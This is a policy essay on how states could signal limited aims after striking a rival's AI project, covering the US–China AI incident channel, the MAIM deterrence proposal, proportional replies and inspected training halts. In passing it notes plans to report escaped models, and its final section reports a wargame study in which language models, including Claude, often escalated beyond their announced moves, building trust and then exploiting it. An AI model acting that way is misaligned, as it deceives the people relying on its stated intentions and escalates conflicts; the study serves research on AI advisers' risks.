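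Sending a message through a go-between works only if the recipient trusts the go-between. In October 1950, the Indian ambassador K. M. Panikkar passed on Zhou Enlai's warning, but American officials considered him too sympathetic to China, which made the warning easier to dismiss. Even a trusted go-between can't supply details the sender left out. Iran's 2020 message to Iraq, for example, didn't name the target bases.

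A go-between may also alter a message or add to it. In May 2003 Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, sent Washington a proposal for wide-ranging talks with Iran. American officials couldn't tell how much of it came from Iran's leaders and how much from Guldimann, and didn't pursue it. A state can reduce this risk by sending the same written text through two go-betweens, so the recipient can compare the versions. But this takes time and gives more people a chance to leak the message.

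### What makes a message believable

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and a liar can send it as easily as an honest sender. "We have finished" is cheap talk, even over a secure line between presidents. The recipient may still believe it when both sides want the same outcome. Johnson had little to gain by lying about the Saratoga's aircraft, since a clash with Soviet forces would have hurt him too.

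An attacker that truthfully says it has finished can't count on being believed, but it can add details that the recipient can check. Suppose again that a target sees a 30% chance that its attacker is expansive. If every attacker would call to say it had finished, the call leaves that estimate at 30%. Now suppose every attacker would also promise to move its two aircraft carriers 500 kilometers away by noon, and that 90% of limited attackers and 20% of expansive ones would keep the promise. The target's estimate falls to about 9% if its satellites see the ships leave, and rises to about 77% if the ships are still there at noon.

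A hotline call helps because the attacker can tell the target where and when to look for signs that the strikes are limited. But if the attacker promises to move a ship and the ship breaks down, it will look like it lied, so it should promise only what it can control. The attacker also has to reveal something about its forces, which it may not want to do while it still fears retaliation.

Sabotage of an AI project offers fewer details of this kind, because the victim can't watch hackers leave as it can watch ships.

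### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first between the United States and China since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American officials then announced plans for an incident line, before the two presidents met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel therefore rests on what each government published afterwards.

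A White House fact sheet issued on 25 September promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry described the arrangements in nearly the same way. The main difference was that Washington wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". China said it respected the American term, and neither side has suggested that the difference in wording changes the channel's scope.

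In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel will let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, and that the dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said competition would continue, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026). The reports leave it unclear whether the channel already works, because Sputnik says the two countries "are establishing" it, while etnet describes a mechanism they have already set up.

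Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead the dialogue, but neither government has said who would answer an urgent call. The thresholds for an alert are also unclear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China has often suspended military contacts first when it was angry with Washington, so it may be more willing to keep a line open between economic officials. But the people who would order a strike, or a reply to one, would not be on that line. A trade dispute could also disrupt that line. In mid-November Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

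### Accidents or attacks?

It is unclear from the published descriptions whether "incident" includes a deliberate attack. Officials' statements since then mostly concern accidents. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* summarizes the aims given by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, which cited people involved in the talks. They wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules for reporting a model that escapes, including how soon each side must report the escape and what information it must share.

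Experts outside the negotiations expect much the same. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cites an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command. The governments have not adopted her proposed categories.

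A missile strike on a data center fits neither of her categories, because it is not an accident and need not involve AI. A government could still use the channel to discuss such a strike. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a link built for nuclear notifications, and later extended to cyber incidents, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. But nothing Washington or Beijing has published requires either side to give notice of an attack, explain one, or answer a victim that asks whether more attacks are coming.

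Even an accident may be hard to report in time. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that runaway agents were not a deliberate attack. The official making the call might not know what had happened, just as OpenAI did not know in the first week after the attack on Hugging Face. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other.

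Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details of the channel. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In any case, the agreement would limit how a state launches an attack but wouldn't help the victim understand one.

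China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that it took place. They may have postponed it or met without announcing it.

They also haven't disclosed how serious an incident must be, how quickly a warning must follow, or what the recipient should do with it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A government that reports an escaped model may have to reveal what the model can do and how it got out, which its rival would want to know even without a crisis.

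## Why might a strike meant only to slow an AI project look like a bid for dominance?

Suppose an attacker truthfully tells its rival over a hotline that it only wanted to slow the rival's AI project by a year. The rival may believe this and still feel threatened, because delaying one state in a two-way race by a year lets the other gain a year on it. If both think the winner will dominate, the victim has little reason to care whether its attacker wanted dominance or just a delay.

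An attacker following the MAIM proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues would see itself as preventing a bid for dominance, but the victim could see the strike itself as such a bid.

### From delay to dominance

A delay helps the attacker even if its own project doesn't speed up. In a hypothetical race, the leading state expects to build a superintelligent system in 24 months and the follower in 30.

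| Strike | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 30 | Leader is first by 6 months |
| Leader delays follower by 12 months | Month 24 | Month 42 | Leader is first by 18 months |
| Follower delays leader by 12 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | Follower is first by 6 months |
| Follower delays leader by 4 months | Month 28 | Month 30 | Leader is first by 2 months |

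A 12-month delay triples the leader's advantage or puts the follower ahead, depending on who attacks.

A strike meant only to slow a rival's AI project can look like a bid for dominance if a short lead could be decisive. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes a decisive strategic advantage as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance. If a six-month lead is enough to gain that position, a follower who is six months behind and sets the leader back by 12 months gains it instead. The follower may only have wanted to avoid being dominated, but the leader now faces the same danger.

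The follower could promise not to use its new lead, but the victim would have little reason to rely on that promise. This is the commitment problem that Powell describes. The promise would also have to bind whoever governs when the system is finished, and today's leaders don't know what the system will make possible.

The delay is also temporary. Once the victim has rebuilt, the attacker faces the same danger as before and has the same reason to strike. The victim can therefore guess roughly when the attacker will be tempted to break a promise to stop. By contrast, Iran fired at Al Udeid to answer an American raid, and the passing of a year did not by itself renew that reason.

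### How much time would a strike buy?

A quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese computing power estimates that they would delay the target country's development of superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model starts from forecasts of the world's computing power and how it is divided. China now has about 14% of the total, and the model assumes this share will fall to 9% by the time of a strike, as imports, smuggling and remote access become harder. The model also estimates how computing power speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. It then removes some of a country's computing power and calculates how much later that country would reach superintelligence.

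| Attack | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50% to 90% of existing computing power | Little delay, because the country adds more each year than it did the year before |
| Destroy the leading chip factories in Taiwan and China | Peak delay almost ten times as long, but little effect once the victim has installed the chips it needs |
| Do both | Not much more peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
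| Do both, then destroy 90% of new computing power every month | Much longer delay |

In none of these scenarios did an attack in the last year before superintelligence delay it by more than three years.

The results assume that the victim keeps building at its planned pace, whatever the cost. If investors refused to pay for data centers that might be bombed, the delay could be longer. But the victim could shorten the delay by giving 90% of its surviving computing power to its leading company for research. In the model, this nearly cancels out the delay from a strike on both computing power and chip factories. After a lighter attack, the leading company could have more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

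The model depends heavily on forecasts of how quickly AI will help improve itself, so its range is only a rough guide. It also leaves out attacks on researchers. But it points to several reasons why a strike meant only to cause delay might not look limited.

To delay an AI project by several years, an attacker would have to destroy at least several dozen sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organization RAND put the number of AI-related targets in each country's homeland in the hundreds, and they think neither country could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons. By either estimate, even a strike with a limited purpose would be a large military operation.

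Repeated attacks are the best way to cause a long delay, so a state that promised a single night of strikes would be promising the least effective kind of attack. A victim that had done similar calculations would expect the attacker to be disappointed with the results and strike again.

Attacks on chip factories work best early, when the attacker has the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. The rival would probably see an early attack as an unprovoked attempt to cripple a major industry. But if the attacker waited until both governments could see the danger, the rival would already have installed most of the chips it needed.

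### How higher stakes change the target's choice

Under the earlier rule, a target replies in full if its estimate of the probability that the attacker has expansive aims is above C/(C + L), where C is the harm from a needless escalation and L is the loss from wrongly holding back. With C at 1 and L at 4, the threshold was 20%. A restrained opening lowered the estimate from 30% to 19%, just below the threshold, so the target would not reply in full.

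Suppose the target thinks an AI lead would be decisive, which raises L to 20 and lowers the threshold to 1/21, or about 5%. After the same restrained opening, the target's estimate is still 19%, about four times the threshold, so the target replies in full.

Two other signals from the earlier examples would also fail. A quiet day after the restrained opening lowered the estimate to about 12%. In a separate example, keeping a promise to move two aircraft carriers away lowered the estimate from 30% to about 9%.

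A signal of limited aims can persuade the target to hold back only if expansive attackers send it much less often than limited ones. The target starts with odds of 30 to 70 that the attacker is expansive, and holds back only if they fall to 1 to 20 or below. Dividing 1/20 by 30/70 gives about 0.12, so an expansive attacker must send the signal no more than about 12% as often as a limited one. If 90% of limited attackers send it, at most about 10% of expansive ones can do so, compared with 50% in the original example.

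The rule also assumes that the target loses nothing by holding back against a limited attacker. That may be wrong in an AI race, since the delay itself can put the target behind. Let M be the harm from that delay, and suppose a full reply would undo it by setting back the attacker's project too. The threshold then becomes

(C − M)/(C − M + L).

If M is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. If M is greater than C, the target does better by replying in full even if it is certain that the attacker will stop. Better signals of limited aims can't help then, because the target already believes the aims are limited.

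Fear of nuclear war, by contrast, favors restraint because it makes needless escalation worse. If L stays at 20 but C rises from 1 to 5, and M is again zero, the threshold returns to 20% and the target can hold back at 19%. High stakes therefore make restraint harder only if L grows faster than C. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they add that a state might risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. They are discussing the first attack, but a victim choosing its reply would have to weigh the same dangers.

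### What makes a preventive attack more likely?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) study whether a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

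A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables it uses:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects
- how effective an attack would be
- how much an attack would cost
- whether the state thinks that it will face conflict or excessive demands from its rival anyway

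According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and if they expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first. Slow adoption of AI would lower the risk, because a state that fell behind might think it had time to catch up.

The beliefs that make an attack more likely would also make the attacker's assurances harder to accept. If the target shares those beliefs, its L is very large. Even if it doesn't, it can infer from the attack that the attacker probably does.

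In a hypothetical case, a government initially sees a 20% chance that its rival considers AI decisive. A rival that does has a 10% chance of attacking the government's data centers in a given crisis, compared with 1% for any other rival. After an attack, the chance that the rival considers AI decisive rises to about 71%. The government now faces a rival that probably thinks it can win permanently and has just improved its chances of doing so.

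The finding about monopolies makes the problem worse, because a state protecting its monopoly is already ahead, like the leader that stretched its advantage from 6 months to 18. It may sincerely fear what its rival would do with AGI. But if it attacks to remain the only state with AGI, its victim would be largely right to call the attack a bid for dominance.

The study also says that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought they could remove a threat to their survival without causing a general war. They would be counting on their victim to hold back. Governments that overestimate how clearly they can signal restraint are therefore more likely to attack.

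### How a proposal to study strikes was received

No state has openly attacked a frontier AI project to stop it, so there is no direct evidence of how a victim would interpret such a strike. An argument in 2026 shows how one Chinese newspaper interpreted a discussion of the idea.

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by former White House official Jacob Stokes. It makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to run an exercise on what might lead the United States to intervene against a Chinese AGI project and how it could do so. Another is to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI that cover AGI. A third is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first.

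In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missile and bomb attacks the "most dangerous" option. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He wanted agencies to consider strikes before China had AGI, but also to weigh the risk of a general war.

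Stokes was asking the government to study an option he considered very dangerous. TechRadar's headline said he wanted to bomb Chinese data centers. The headline did not distinguish planning for an attack from recommending one, although the article quoted his warning about escalation.

Global Times, a newspaper published by the Chinese Communist Party's People's Daily, went further in its reply. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said American efforts to contain China's technology had slipped into "fantasies of force". It described the report as an extreme expression of a desire for technological hegemony. It also pointed to CNAS's ties to past American governments and warned that the report's ideas might later become official policy.

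Global Times acknowledged that Stokes had warned of escalation, but it misread his remark that policymakers should work backwards from the science of AI to its policy implications, as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons. The paper took this as an admission that he had set out to influence policy from the start.

The editorial shows how one Chinese outlet interpreted the idea, not what Beijing's policy is. Global Times is often more aggressive than Chinese diplomats, and an English-language editorial may be meant to discourage Americans as much as to inform them. Chinese officials can also read the original report and judge it for themselves.

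Views varied among Chinese-language outlets. Huaqiao Wang, a news site covering Canada's Chinese community, condemned the proposal but noted that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future.

That distinction between a think tank and a government would not apply to an actual strike. China would have to interpret an official American act, probably in much less time than the week between the report and the editorial.

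### Would an AI lead be decisive?

The fear of dominance depends on the belief that the first state to build a very powerful AI system can use it to overpower the others. Several analysts doubt this. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. That might sometimes be unworkable, or cost more than other ways of doing the same thing.

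Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. New weapons would still have to be built in factories, and scientific discoveries would need testing. He therefore doubts there will be a single moment when one state can impose its will on everyone else.

Nuclear weapons also make dominance harder to achieve. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a nuclear power's countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm it, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House produced with RAND. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would cause strategic surprise only if its applications were both transparent and part of a state's military capabilities.

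If these writers are right, a strike that sets the target back a year does not end its independence. The attacker would gain a temporary advantage, and the target could respond in other ways. In the earlier example, L might be closer to 4 than to 20, so the restrained opening would again be enough to make the target hold back.

However, this affects the victim's decision only if the victim believes it. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. A cabinet whose advisers have warned for years that a lead of several months could be decisive is unlikely to change its mind when it is attacked. The objection is therefore better evidence that the fear is exaggerated than that governments won't act on it.

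### Chinese and American leaders may see the race differently

Chinese leaders may not share the belief that makes a delay so frightening. The CNAS report finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but that, unlike in Silicon Valley, it is not the AI community's main goal and may never be. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts don't expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They see a more gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

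Beijing could then see an American strike as a grave attack on China's territory and economy, but not necessarily as an attempt to dominate China forever. China might still retaliate heavily, for the same reasons it would if the United States bombed a port.

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American officials who believe this would probably see a Chinese strike on an American data center as an attempt to win. The United States could therefore find it easier than China to present the same kind of strike as limited.

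Chinese views could also change quickly, as in the example where the probability rose from 20% to 71%. An American strike would be strong evidence that Washington considers AI decisive. Chinese leaders who had dismissed that idea might wonder what the Americans knew, so the strike could create the fear of dominance that its planners had hoped was absent.

### Attacking out of fear

A state that is losing the race may attack only because it is afraid. In the hypothetical race, a follower that delays the leader by four months is still two months behind. The leader's officials could reasonably conclude that the follower wanted to avoid falling further behind or to gain time for talks, and did not expect to dominate anyone. This is an objection to inferring what the attacker wants from what the strike achieves.

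China's position makes this explanation plausible. It has less computing power than the United States, would have to destroy more targets, and is less able to strike across an ocean. It also depends on American-designed chips, so an attack on their supply would damage its own projects. If the United States retaliated in proportion, China could end up further behind. A government that attacked under those conditions would more likely be desperate than confident of victory.

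A strike meant only to help China catch up would have to delay American projects by the right amount. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best American models lead China's by months. If a strike delayed American projects by one to five years while China's kept going, China would end up further ahead than the United States is now. If the United States concentrated its surviving chips in one company, the same strike might cause hardly any delay. China couldn't credibly promise such a delay, because its length would depend on damage China couldn't predict and on how the United States responded.

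A state's fear is also a poor predictor of what it will do after the danger has passed. If the strike worked better than expected, a frightened state that had been behind in AI would take the lead. Its officials could have been honest about their motives on the night of the strike and still decide a year later to keep the advantage.

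## Which signals of restraint would survive in an AI crisis?

An attacker that intends to stop needs a signal that its target can check and that an attacker with wider aims would rarely send. That standard is high in an AI crisis. In the earlier example, a target that thinks an AI lead would be decisive holds back only if it puts the chance that the attacker has wider aims below about 5%. Few of the signals that Iran, Israel and the United States used between 2020 and 2025 would meet that standard.

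Those exchanges are also a better guide to retaliation than to an initial attack. Iran struck Ain al-Asad, Israel and Al Udeid in response to earlier attacks, and it could stop once it had retaliated. A state that attacks a rival's AI project to slow it down would be acting more like the United States when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

### Warnings before a preventive strike

Iran lost little by giving notice of its missile strike on Al Udeid, because the American aircraft had already left and much of the strike's purpose was to be seen. Notice can do more to undermine a preventive strike, which has to destroy something to succeed. One Iranian official's account suggests that Washington's notice of its June raid let Iran move most of its enriched uranium out. If so, the notice may have kept the United States from destroying much of what it wanted to destroy.

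With a few hours' notice, an AI developer couldn't move its chips, but it could copy its model weights and send its researchers home. In a hypothetical case, a developer is four months into a training run and would need two months to find other chips. A strike that destroys the only copy of its work delays the developer by six months. If a warning lets it save a copy, the delay is two months. An attacker that needs a six-month delay would have to strike without warning, even if it would never strike again. The target therefore learns little from the lack of a warning, because attackers with limited aims and those with broader ones have the same reason to keep quiet.

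Developers can often go back to an earlier saved version of a model, as MIRI points out in discussing sabotage. If copies already exist elsewhere, the attacker gives up less by warning of a strike, but the warning is also a less convincing sign of restraint.

Ten minutes' notice would give the night shift time to leave, but not time for much else. Almost any attacker could give that much warning with little disadvantage to itself, so the warning would be poor evidence of limited aims. It could still help prevent a war, because the absence of American deaths probably did more to end the exchanges of 2020 and 2025 than any message did.

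The victim of the first strike has more use for Iran's methods. It could announce a strike on an empty data center, hit it, and declare the matter closed. But that works only if the reply is mainly for show. A victim that also wants to set the attacker's project back as far as its own was set back would have to strike without notice.

### What a single training site would show

Striking a single training site wouldn't show that an attacker's aims are limited, because an attacker with broader aims would also want to destroy that site, probably first. The site may also serve banks and military users, as the Gulf data centers perhaps did, and the victim could then see the strike as an attack on its economy or its army.

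The attacker may also choose the wrong site. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that mistakenly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. If the state fires missiles at that data center, the victim will know that no such project was there, so it will look for another motive and is likely to suspect a worse one than the attacker had.

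An attacker could reveal more about its aims by sparing targets such as chip factories, the power grid and researchers. Sparing chip factories means giving up an advantage, because an attacker that planned to hold its rival back for years would want them destroyed. Late in a race, however, the rival may already have the chips it needs, and the attacker could still strike the factories a week later.

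Separate buildings for AI training would make targets easier to interpret. For those who favor the MAIM proposal, Delaney also suggests that projects forgo the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival can see more of the project and use hackers instead of missiles. Governments would find separate buildings easier to accept than weaker security, since a rival that can sabotage a project can usually steal from it too.

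### What equals a ruined training run?

In June 2025, Trump and Iranian officials could both say that Iran had fired one missile for each American bomb. Damage to an AI project can't be matched by a count like that. Suppose the leading state has a million advanced chips and its rival has 200,000. The rival destroys 100,000 of the leader's chips, and the leader wants to reply in proportion. Destroying the same number would eliminate half of the rival's chips, while destroying the same share, a tenth, would eliminate only 20,000.

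| Leader's rule for a fair reply | Rival's chips destroyed | Share of rival's total |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of chips | 100,000 | 50% |
| Same share of the total | 20,000 | 10% |
| Same delay | Unknown | Unknown |

A leader that counts the chips destroyed would think its reply matched the attack, but a rival that counts the share of each side's chips destroyed would see a reply five times as large as its own attack and would have grounds to strike again. Both sides care more about delay, but neither can measure the other's delay, and each has a reason to misstate its own.

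Covert sabotage makes matching harder still. If an attacker ruins a training run and nobody outside the company notices, the victim's reply looks to the public like the opening attack. The government that began the exchange can then tell its people that it was attacked first. To prevent this, the victim would have to publish proof of the sabotage, which might reveal how far along its project was.

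### Questions a hotline can answer

A hotline helps most when a government wants to know what happened, for example after AI agents break into a laboratory by accident. A call would also help before a strike, when a state suspects its rival is training a dangerous system at a particular site. The rival could explain what the site is for and offer evidence.

When a government asks its attacker over a hotline what it wants, the attacker can claim limited aims whether or not it has them, and a rival with a secret project would deny having one. In both cases the hotline is useful mainly for arranging something that the other side can check, such as an inspection, which takes much longer than a phone call.

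### A ladder that both sides know

States could try to prepare stronger assurances in advance, such as an escalation ladder like MAIM's. Delaney argues that climbing such a ladder can communicate a state's limits even if nobody agreed on them beforehand. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a wider war.

An attacker with expansive aims could follow the same escalation ladder at first with almost no extra effort, since a long campaign would also begin with spying and hidden code. The ladder is more useful for exposing an attacker that ignores it. If a state said it would begin with cyberattacks but began with missiles, its rival would have good reason to doubt its other statements too. The victim can usually tell which rung an open attack belongs on, but it may not know that a covert one has happened.

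The two sides may also rank the same act differently. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Washington could therefore place an act near the top of its escalation ladder that Beijing places near the bottom.

Everyone who might act on the ladder also has to know about it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and cites a nuclear safety saying that someone always fails to get the word.

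### Terms for stopping

The attacker could instead say what its rival must do to avoid another strike. "Stop letting AI systems do AI research without people, and we will not attack again" combines a threat with an assurance. But this works only if the rival can comply and the attacker can see that it has. Most criticism of MAIM concerns those two conditions.

David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that the line is clear enough. AI companies already use AI in their research and hand over a little more of it each year, so no single step plainly crosses into full automation. Developers improve their systems broadly, and a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this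 from outside the companies.

MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But the threat is supposed to take effect when a rival crosses a line, and without inspections nobody can see whether it has. A state could get around this by threatening something else, such as an unrelated AI project or a port, until its rival let inspectors in, but that would make its aims look much wider than they were.

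Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable event, a missile launch, and that AI has no equivalent. They also expect distributed or underground computing to hide some projects. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a hair-trigger balance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation on their own is a usable red line. They say most projections expect that process to take months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and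 no rival has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. Continuing talks between governments could make vague lines clearer. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility and sudden advances would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

The power grid example is reasonable evidence that a vague threat can work, although rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons. It is much weaker evidence that a vague assurance can work. A vague threat can deter a state that is unsure where the line is, because the state can stay well away from it. But a state that has just lost a data center needs to know what will prevent the next strike. If the attacker can't say, or can later claim that the line was always somewhere else, the victim has no clear terms to comply with.

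MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of chips in large data centers. Both are easier to monitor, which might make false reports of violations much rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker promises not to strike while its rival complies, but its spies wrongly report a violation in 5% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false report is about 46%. If the promise instead covers the construction of large data centers, and the error rate is 0.5% a month, the chance is about 6%.

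The earlier line would require the rival to give up more, including many ordinary uses of AI. An attacker with expansive aims could offer these terms as easily as one with limited aims, and might prefer them because compliance would weaken its rival. Stated terms are therefore little evidence of limited aims unless the attacker accepts them too.

### Halting one's own project

Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI development if the United States slowed down. Halting its own project would help an attacker signal limited aims, because it would be giving up what an attacker with broader aims wants most.

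In the hypothetical race from the previous section, a follower that delayed the leader by 12 months and kept working finished six months ahead. If the follower also halts its own project for 12 months, it finishes in month 42, six months behind the leader, just as it would have without the strike. The leader loses a year but keeps its six-month lead, so it has less reason to strike back to restore the balance.

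A halt could also meet the 5% standard. Suppose 60% of limited attackers would stop their own projects under inspection, but only 5% of expansive ones would. After seeing a halt, the target would lower its estimated probability that the attacker is expansive from 30% to about 3%. If inspections are poor and 25% of expansive attackers would fake a halt, the estimate would fall only to about 15%, and the target would reply in full.

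Inspection is therefore the weak point of a training halt. A rival might be able to detect from above that a large data center had gone cold. But if the data center went on serving customers, only inspectors or special monitoring equipment could show that it wasn't also training a new model. Researchers could also keep improving their methods with far fewer chips, then use those methods as soon as the halt ended. *Against racing to AGI* considers large computing sites relatively easy to monitor for now, but expects better algorithms and distributed training to make such sites less necessary in time. It also warns that inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to compliance.

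A victim would also have to admit inspectors from a country that had just attacked it, or send its own there, while its generals were urging it to retaliate. Governments would have to agree on the procedures and test the equipment long before a crisis. With those preparations in place, the attacker could offer a mutual halt before striking. The most convincing assurance may therefore be more useful for avoiding a strike than for limiting one.

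A state's promise about how it will use its lead faces the commitment problem described earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney mentions that the United States could bind a future government by writing into its models' rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor model without that rule. He thinks Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. China would also need proof that the rule worked and that no unrestricted copy existed.

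### Restraint and resilience

Some RAND researchers would rather states gave up the idea of preventive strikes. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's projects, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI systems harder to disable. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. An attacker with expansive aims would readily sign such a promise, so most of the protection has to come from the other measures.

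In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster and keep options open however AI develops, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

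Resilience could make restraint easier, much as missile defense did in 2024. If backup sites and spare chips prevent four-fifths of the target's loss from wrongly holding back, its threshold for a full reply rises from about 5% to 20%. A restrained opening, which lowered the target's estimate that the attacker has wider aims to 19%, would then be just enough to prevent a full reply, even though the signal is no more convincing than before.

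Resilience could also look like preparation for a bid for dominance. The MAIM proposal advises states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and refuses transparency and talks despite earlier sabotage, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Mazarr disagrees, arguing that nuclear peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which meant neither could gain from striking first.

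How threatening a protective measure looks depends on what it protects. Backup power and spare copies of ordinary services threaten nobody, but an underground training site can protect a dangerous project as well as a harmless one, and a rival that sees the digging may decide to strike before the site is finished. Mazarr's plan includes both transparency and hiding and dispersing AI facilities, but a state that hides some of its data centers will find it harder to prove in a later crisis that it has stopped using them.

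### How AI advisers might read the signals

Governments may consult AI systems about whether an attacker means to stop. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. These early studies mostly used single decisions or simple payoffs, so neither side could build a reputation.

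In a longer test, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

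On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level moves and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

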